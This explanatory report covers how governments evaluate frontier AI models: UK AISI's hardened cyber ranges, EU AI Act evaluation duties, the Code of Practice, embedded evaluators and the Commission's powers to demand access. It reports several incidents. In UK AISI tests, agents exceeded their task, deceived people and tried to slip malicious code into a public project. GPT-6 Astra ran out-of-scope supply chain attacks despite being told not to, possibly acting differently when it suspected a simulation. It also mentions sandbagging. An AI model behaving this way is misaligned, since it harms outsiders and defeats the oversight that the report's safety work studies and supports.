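UK AISI tried to close part of the gap with a harder range, "Zero Energy", which it spent five months building with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The NCSC helped to review the design. The simulated company had much stronger protection, and the designers did not deliberately leave a route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

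UK AISI announced on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts at its hardened cyber range and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took about 43 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

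This is much stronger evidence than three successes in ten, but it has limits. The range had automatic protection but no security team watching it. The simulated company was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. An error in the set-up also let the models start further inside the network than the designers intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. UK AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed. Both views can be right, because the range was easier than a real company in some respects and the institute may not have found the best way to use the models.

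### Agents on the live internet

The most serious failure in UK AISI's own testing came in July 2026. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. To see what a capable attacker could do, they had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the internet connected, which was normal for such tests. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and took action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

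Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. UK AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. Some of the tasks also contained mistakes that made them appear to the agents to have no legitimate solution. These mistakes explain only part of the behaviour, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

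Internet access had been the default on these ranges, but the institute then began requiring staff to justify it for each test. It is also building finer controls over what an agent can reach and introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. Designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and must check that each task can be solved within the rules. The institute also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and planned an outside review by METR.

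In September, UK AISI reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, run in a simulation with no live systems and with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model carried out complete attacks on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The institute also ran all the "Zero Energy" tests with the internet off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

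This caution can make tests less realistic, and the July tests were more realistic partly because they were less safe. Real attackers can download tools and look things up, so a model tested without internet access may perform worse than it would for them. A simulation protects outsiders, but the more obviously artificial it is, the less evaluators can infer from the results about how the model would behave elsewhere.

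### Money, staff and gaps in access

UK AISI's budget is around $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, based on figures in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Most of the cost of a hard test seems to come from people and preparation. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at "Zero Energy" used about $2,000 worth of tokens at the median price, which is little compared with the cost of spending five months building the test.

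In June 2023 the government department responsible for UK AISI employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to many of the companies whose models it tests. Its technical staff is probably much larger now, because it has since added work on subjects including fraud, persuasion and the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally.

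It is harder to establish how often companies refuse access or grant it late. UK AISI's list of updates has many entries about partnerships and completed tests and none about a developer that turned it down. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because the institute depends on companies' goodwill and has good reason not to embarrass them, and a test that never took place leaves no results to publish. The agreements that Granados Hernández lists do not include one with xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI. That could mean a refusal, a negotiation still under way or an incomplete list.

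The limits that UK AISI describes are mostly about time. In 2024 it named tight deadlines before release as a main difficulty. It received the stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview only after publishing its first results on the model. It still had better access than EU officials, who had trouble getting any access to Mythos.

### Towards legal powers?

The British government has so far talked about stronger oversight without giving UK AISI a right to test models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave a speech on security in October 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, covered it as a set of new pledges and asked whether they went far enough. Later that month Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew. Companies that trust the institute with unreleased models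 might be less forthcoming if it could also punish them, but without the power to compel access, it can lose that access whenever a company changes its mind.

On 30 November, Burnham told the parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that UK AISI thought AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to control them, though it was not certain. According to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026), he has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

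Burnham's proposals are mainly international. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. One of his four proposed principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards for the governments to discuss, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

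Burnham kept to the language of a voluntary scheme when addressing the companies. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asks them to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The independent checks Burnham wants would be possible under the present agreements as long as every important developer cooperates. Parliament would have to pass a law to guarantee checks on a developer that does not.

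## What EU law requires a developer to evaluate

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, whatever the developers have agreed with CAISI or UK AISI. The Act states this duty in a few lines, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply, so what they have to do in practice depends partly on whether they have signed.

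### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve.

Capabilities are hard to measure while a model is in training, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives the same threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach this threshold in just under twelve days.

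The threshold is crude because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. Under the Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, based on criteria such as the model's benchmark results and number of users.

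Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that has planned a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

Under Articles 53 and 54, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and what it found, with some relief for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

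### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the evaluation must include adversarial testing such as red-teaming. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It must also protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack.

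The article does not list specific tests, set a pass mark or impose a waiting period before release. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act) mentions testing before a model first goes on the market, and allows the developer to do it internally or use independent outside testers. Commissioner Virkkunen's claim that external experts are compulsory is therefore close to correct only for companies that have signed the Code.

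### From risk identification to the release decision

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Its lead drafters were independent experts appointed by the Commission. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for assessing and reducing systemic risks. During development it runs lighter evaluations, often automated, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market.

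The assessment starts with a list of risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- helping someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights. The list covers more risks than CAISI concentrates on, so even after a complete set of CAISI tests, a signatory would still have to assess manipulation and loss of control.

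For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur and then evaluates the model. It can use question sets, red-teaming, simulations or uplift studies, and must include some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. It combines the results with outside information, such as past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a category such as "moderate" or "critical".

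To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company then compares the model with "systemic risk tiers" that it has defined in its Framework, mostly in terms of capability. A tier for cyber risk might be the ability to take over a well-defended network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company also adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again.

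The procedure's weak point is that the company chooses the tiers and decides whether its model has reached them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the Code lets developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Her best example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company could count refusals as failures and report lower capabilities. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of such choices and ask every developer to explain its own.

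Her criticism is fair, but the developer's discretion has limits. Signatories have to justify their criteria to the AI Office, which can ask for more information and disagree. The harder problem is that the AI Office has no common scale for comparing different companies' tiers.

### What counts as a proper test

Under Appendix 3 of the Code, evaluations in the full assessment must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which covers internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". A company might achieve this by using large samples and keeping test questions out of the training data. External validity means that results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. An evaluation is reproducible if other researchers can obtain consistent results with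 the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is the hardest of these to achieve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the particular settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to systems of several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, so at least one of its drafters doubts that current methods can fully do what it asks.

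The appendix also requires testers to draw out the model's abilities (elicitation) at least as well as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios would. If a scenario involves a skilled criminal group that retrains a stolen model, a few simple prompts are not enough. Testers must also give the model the tools it is likely to have in use and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

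The evaluation team must have "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and technical data such as activations (the internal signals a model produces as it processes text). The team must also get information about the training data and earlier test results, and enough computing power, staff and engineering help.

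The company must give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Samwald and colleagues add, as an example, that a period of "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". That is about four weeks, close to the maximum of 30 days in the American executive order and longer than the one or two weeks UK AISI planned for its first round of tests. The figure is a guide rather than a fixed minimum, so a company that allowed ten days would have to explain why ten were enough for that risk and method. This would probably be easier for a familiar automated test than for a new study with human participants.

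### Independent external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the internal ones. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, keep their systems secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. They are entitled to the same standard of access, information, time and resources as the internal team, though people with access to an unreleased model's weights may have to pass a background check. Signatories may not store or analyse the external evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission.

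The rule has two exceptions. One applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a given risk, in which case the company needs no external evaluators for that risk. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code appeared or have completed the full assessment, and the company must know it as well as it would know one of its own models. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also have no other reason to expect the new model to be more dangerous.

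This exception applies to each risk separately. A developer that improves its model's hacking skills but not its knowledge of biology would need external evaluators for cyber risk, but might not need them for biological risk. A model that sets new records in every risk area could not qualify, so the exception mostly helps smaller and cheaper versions of existing models.

The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must search early, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days", and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. (These 20 days are separate from the 20 days for testing.) A company that began its search only a month before launch would have trouble claiming that it had started early. If nobody suitable is available, the company can release the model without external evaluation, but must allow for the extra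 uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

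### Do government institutes count?

The Code does not mention government institutes as evaluators. It defines "independent external" as a person or organisation that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. Governments fund UK AISI and CAISI, so these institutes seem to fit the definition better than many private evaluators that depend on developers' fees.

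The drafting history weakly supports a similar conclusion. The Decoder reported that the first draft named the AI Office as a possible external tester, alongside other third parties. The final text names no testers. The drafters may have wanted to prevent a regulator from testing a model for a company and then judging that company's compliance, but the change does not show that they meant to exclude foreign institutes.

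A UK AISI test could therefore count towards Appendix 3.5 if it covered the right risk and met the same standards of rigour, elicitation and access as any other external evaluation. A few days of automated testing on an early checkpoint probably would not count. The later discussion of recognition covers whether the AI Office would rely on the findings.

The Code also does not give any particular institute a right to test. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Appendix 3.5 allows this as long as another qualified evaluator tests the model or an exception applies.

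### The Model Report and its deadlines

The signatory reports its assessment to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describes how the testers elicited the model's abilities. The company must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score.

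In the table below, "release" means placing the model on the EU market. The first deadline comes from Article 52 of the Act and also applies to developers that haven't signed the Code. The Code sets the other deadlines.

| Deadline | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it | Notify the Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notification, and at least two weeks before release | Approve the Framework, then give the AI Office access within five business days |
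| Before release | Complete the full assessment, with external evaluators unless an exception applies |
| By release | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| Up to 15 business days later | Deliver a delayed Model Report, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and already has an interim report |
| Before a deliberate change that undermines the earlier justification reaches the market | Repeat the full assessment and update the report |
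| At least every six months | Update the report for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| At least every 12 months | Review the Framework |

The company has to evaluate the model before release, but it can deliver the Model Report on release day. The Code also permits a delay, so the AI Office may not see the full results until three weeks after customers start using the model. Until then it has only an interim report with the company's reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape. The Code does not require the company to wait for a reply, as it would if it were applying for a licence. The Commission can intervene later and can test the model itself.

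Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include "any available reports" from external evaluators in the Model Report, but only to the extent that this respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a duty to hand over any available external reports. It leaves out the condition on confidentiality, which could matter a great deal if an evaluator worked with secret material. The word "available" also limits the duty, because an evaluator who gave only spoken feedback would leave no report to submit.

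If no external evaluator took part, the company must explain which exception applied. If one did, the company must explain why it chose that evaluator and describe the access and resources it provided. It may instead have the evaluator send that description directly to the AI Office. Officials can then tell whether an evaluator had, for example, a month with an unrestricted model or three days with the public version.

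Signatories may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it. That exception could affect American developers whose models go through classified tests. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Signatories and everyone else

The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, leaving out the chapters on transparency and copyright, but it has the same evaluation commitments as a full signatory. Meta publicly refused to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list either.

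The two chapters xAI did not sign cover duties that apply to all general-purpose models. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so most signatories may never have to carry out the evaluations in Appendix 3.

A company that has not signed the Code still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. It could, for example, write its own risk assessment, follow another recognised framework and explain how each part corresponds to the Act. It would not have to use external evaluators merely because the Code requires them. But the Act requires testing that reflects the state of the art, and if most leading developers use outside evaluators, a company that relies on its own staff will have to explain more fully why its testing meets that standard.

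CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Officials who assess a non-signatory will probably have it in mind, even if they cannot hold the company to the chapter's wording. Signing mainly saves a company from persuading officials that a different method is as good.

According to the Code's own introduction, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under Article 55, only European harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU formally adopts for a law) give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, although Martino Lena writes that the Code creates one too. The Code is meant to serve until such standards exist.

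### Scoring the evaluators

How well Appendix 3.5 works depends on the evaluators, whom developers choose and often pay. NPR describes these evaluators as facing a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest. In July 2026 the Commission promised to propose criteria for third-party evaluators under the Code.

The AI Office had already held an online workshop on the subject on 15 July, with experts from 19 of the 20 organisations on its list of participants. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes the proposal they discussed, which was to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. To score well, an evaluator should know the risk area, be good at testing models and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

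Participants mostly liked the proposal, but they raised concerns, asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office answered them in a written report but described its answers as current views that may change. It has also said it aims to communicate "parts of" the scoring system, so developers may not learn exactly how it will score an evaluator.

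Financial independence is probably the hardest thing to score. An evaluator that earns 80% of its income from a developer may worry more about annoying it and losing the next contract than one that earns 2%. Yet somebody has to pay for the work, and a strict rule could disqualify many of the few organisations that know how to do it. Europe has especially few of them; the Commission concedes that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

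The scoring system would apply to evaluators engaged by developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop expressly left out the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. An organisation could therefore meet the standard for one role and still have to qualify separately for the other.

### Evaluators inside the company

In embedded evaluation, external evaluators work inside the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for its next workshop defines this as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. External evaluators have usually had access to a model only for a limited time.

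Embedded evaluators can investigate questions that visiting evaluators given only a finished model cannot, such as whether the company ignored a worrying result from an earlier checkpoint or how its staff use an unreleased model. The Code's full assessment is compulsory only before a model goes on the market and after certain later changes, so a model that stays inside the company may get only the lighter evaluations. Embedded evaluators could examine such a model while the company is using it.

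Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the idea of embedding evaluators in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in an essay, and on 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want developers to give evaluators access "equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees". They also call for several evaluation organisations with different expertise, protection from retaliation and freedom to publish, subject to short delays for limited redactions. Evaluators should not belong to a developer or do other significant business with it. They may be paid, but the payment must not depend on what they find.

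Anthropic began carrying out its commitment on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

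METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. At the lowest, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. A large consultancy could conflict with the letter's condition on other business if it also earned money by helping clients use the developer's products.

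OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for what it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is easier to satisfy because it requires only an external auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to the fuller arrangement Altman pledged.

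Embedding evaluators does not automatically satisfy Appendix 3.5. METR's work could count if it tested a particular model before its release, to the Code's standards. A review of Anthropic's general safety practices would not be a model evaluation under the Code. The Code does not require embedding, but if the practice became common, a signatory's duty to follow the state of the art could make it harder to justify not embedding evaluators.

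The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. It has asked experts what additional qualifications embedded evaluators need, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them. It wants proposals on how long they should stay, whether they should see training data and internal incident records, and who should settle disputes over the scope of their work. It also asks when a developer may delay or redact a report, and whether the report should state what is missing. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

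The workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods and rotating evaluators. Evaluators who spend months with a company's staff learn things that no outsider could, but they may also come to share the staff's assumptions or hope for a job there. Regular rotation would reduce that danger, but it would also replace evaluators just as they have learned how the company works.

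## How the European Commission can evaluate a model itself

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to give it access to a model, and then to test the model itself or through experts it appoints, so it does not have to rely on the developer's Model Report. By early December it had sent requests for information, the mildest of its powers, but had not publicly ordered access to any model.

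### From a request for information to a fine

The procedure normally starts with a formal request for documents or other information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Information from outside the AI Office may prompt the request. Businesses that build a model into their own products can complain about its developer, and the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

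The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access to the model. This gives the developer a chance to supply missing evidence and perhaps avoid an evaluation.

*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval.

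The choice of ground matters in an emergency because a compliance check has to wait for an inadequate answer to an information request, while an investigation of systemic risk can start without one. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) mentions only the panel's alert as a trigger for such an investigation, but the Act's phrase "in particular" leaves room for others.

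The Commission then adopts an access decision, which must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access to the model, and the fines for failing to do so. Article 92 sets no time limit for the tests that follow and does not require the Commission to publish the results.

If the Commission finds a breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk, it can use Article 93 to request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold another structured dialogue first. Christoph says the matter could end as EU competition cases can, without a formal finding of infringement, if the developer offers commitments and the Commission makes them legally binding.

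The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a measure under Article 93 and refusing access to a model. The official text has no lower maximum for withholding information or refusing access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. With a lower maximum, a company with something to hide might have found it cheaper to keep the Commission out.

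To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also take account of commitments the developer has made, including those in the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What an access decision can demand

The European Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. Under Article 2 of that regulation, the Commission can demand several forms of access:

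- an application programming interface (API), through which testers send requests to a model on the developer's computers
- internal access, for example to versions and tools that customers never see
- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it

The Commission can order a provider to give it access, up to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Anthropic voluntarily gave METR something close to this. But the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission only wanted to know whether a public chatbot's filters block questions about explosives, it would have trouble justifying a demand for the model's weights.

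The developer must also ensure that technical constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. The decision can specify minimum performance, response time and throughput (how much work the system handles in a given period). A test of agents may need hundreds of long runs, so a developer that restricted the Commission to a few requests a minute could make the test practically impossible while claiming to have granted access.

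The Commission can require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's use of the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise the developer might learn the test questions, work out what officials suspect, or train its next model on the tasks. But logs also help a company notice theft and stop an agent that leaves its test environment. After the incidents of July 2026, including UK AISI's own, it would be reckless to switch off the developer's monitoring unless the Commission replaces it with its own, a problem the regulation does not address.

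The Commission sets the deadline for access in each case. It must consider the interests of those concerned, but the regulation sets no minimum number of days. A developer that wants more time must ask before the deadline expires and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether a delay would harm the investigation.

### How the Commission chooses experts

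The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It normally finds experts through an open call, and it may keep a standing list of people it can appoint without another selection. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also buy evaluation services under the EU's procurement rules.

Besides an expert's recent contracts with developers, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as previous evaluation work for the Commission. Because the period is "at least" 12 months, the Commission may look further back. It has to take a contract into account, but a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission could still appoint METR or Apollo Research, for example, after weighing their agreements with OpenAI.

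Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security. The developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The regulation lets the Commission dismiss an expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The Commission can also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or whose security has become inadequate.

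### Urgent measures and the right to reply

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and demand measures before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can also order interim measures at this stage, such as keeping a model off the market. To order them, it needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

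Interim measures may be the Commission's most powerful tool against a dangerous release, and the one most open to challenge. The implementing regulation that provides for them is based on Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, neither of which mentions interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission cannot create such a power in an implementing regulation. The regulation also doesn't set a maximum duration for the measures or specify how long the developer has to reply.

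The rules on fines give the developer more protection. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The response can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes that contain only evidence. It must be in an official EU language. The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late.

After receiving the preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. A limited number of the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, except for categories such as the Commission's internal documents. They may not share it with the developer. A technical expert can therefore check the Commission's evidence without revealing one developer's secrets to another.

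### One request from start to finish

Suppose an American developer sells access in the EU to a model with systemic risk and reports that the model cannot attack well-defended networks. The AI Office doubts this because the report describes only a few short test runs, so it asks for the full results on 1 February 2027. The developer sends a summary without the records of individual runs. A structured dialogue does not settle the matter. The AI Office consults the Board, and the Commission then orders access to a version of the model with the safeguards removed.

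The table shows how the case might continue. The dates and the Commission's deadlines are invented.

| Step | Date in the example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 1 February 2027 | The Commission sets it: reply by 22 February |
| Structured dialogue | 1 to 12 March | None; the step is optional |
| Consultation of the AI Board | Late March | None, but the step is compulsory |
| Access decision | 5 April | The Commission sets it: access by 19 April |
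| Request for more time | 16 April | The law requires the developer to ask before 19 April; the Commission grants one more week |
| Testing | 26 April to 4 June | The Commission decides how long it needs |
| Opening of proceedings for a fine | 14 June | None |
| Preliminary findings | 1 July | None |
| Developer's written reply | 22 July | The law guarantees at least 21 days; the Commission may allow more |
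| Decision on a fine | Late 2027 | The law sets a limit of five years from the conduct, which each investigative step restarts, normally up to ten years in total |

During the tests, the Commission's experts give the model more time and better tools, and the model takes over a simulated network that the developer had said was beyond its abilities. The developer offers to strengthen its safeguards and repeat its evaluation. The Commission can make that offer binding under Article 93 and still consider a fine for the original, inadequate evaluation. The developer has until at least 22 July to reply to the preliminary findings, because the 21-day period starts on 2 July, the working day after they arrive.

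In this example, four months pass between the first question and the last test. By then the developer may have released a stronger model. UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview were out of date after one month. The Commission could move much faster by investigating systemic risk without first requesting information, and demanding access within days. The law doesn't forbid very short deadlines, but developers would probably challenge them.

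### The requests of August 2026 and what followed

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* both covered the requests on 26 August.

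The Commission sent some developers of the most advanced models questions about safety and security. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the recipients, but said that some providers had not received the request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

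The Commission sent a separate set of questions, on copyright and transparency, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. News reports often merged the two sets. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), for instance, describes the Commission as reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Euractiv's account is more reliable because it comes from an interview with Virkkunen and distinguishes the two sets. The number of companies that had to answer the safety questions is not public but is probably well below 30.

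The documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. The word "simple" may have legal consequences. Mondaq explains that under the rules for certain AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is false or misleading. Euractiv describes a similar approach for models, in which a company risks a fine for not answering only after the Commission sends another request. Article 101 makes no such distinction for requests under Article 91, so a company that ignored a simple request would be relying more on the Commission's practice than on the text of the Act.

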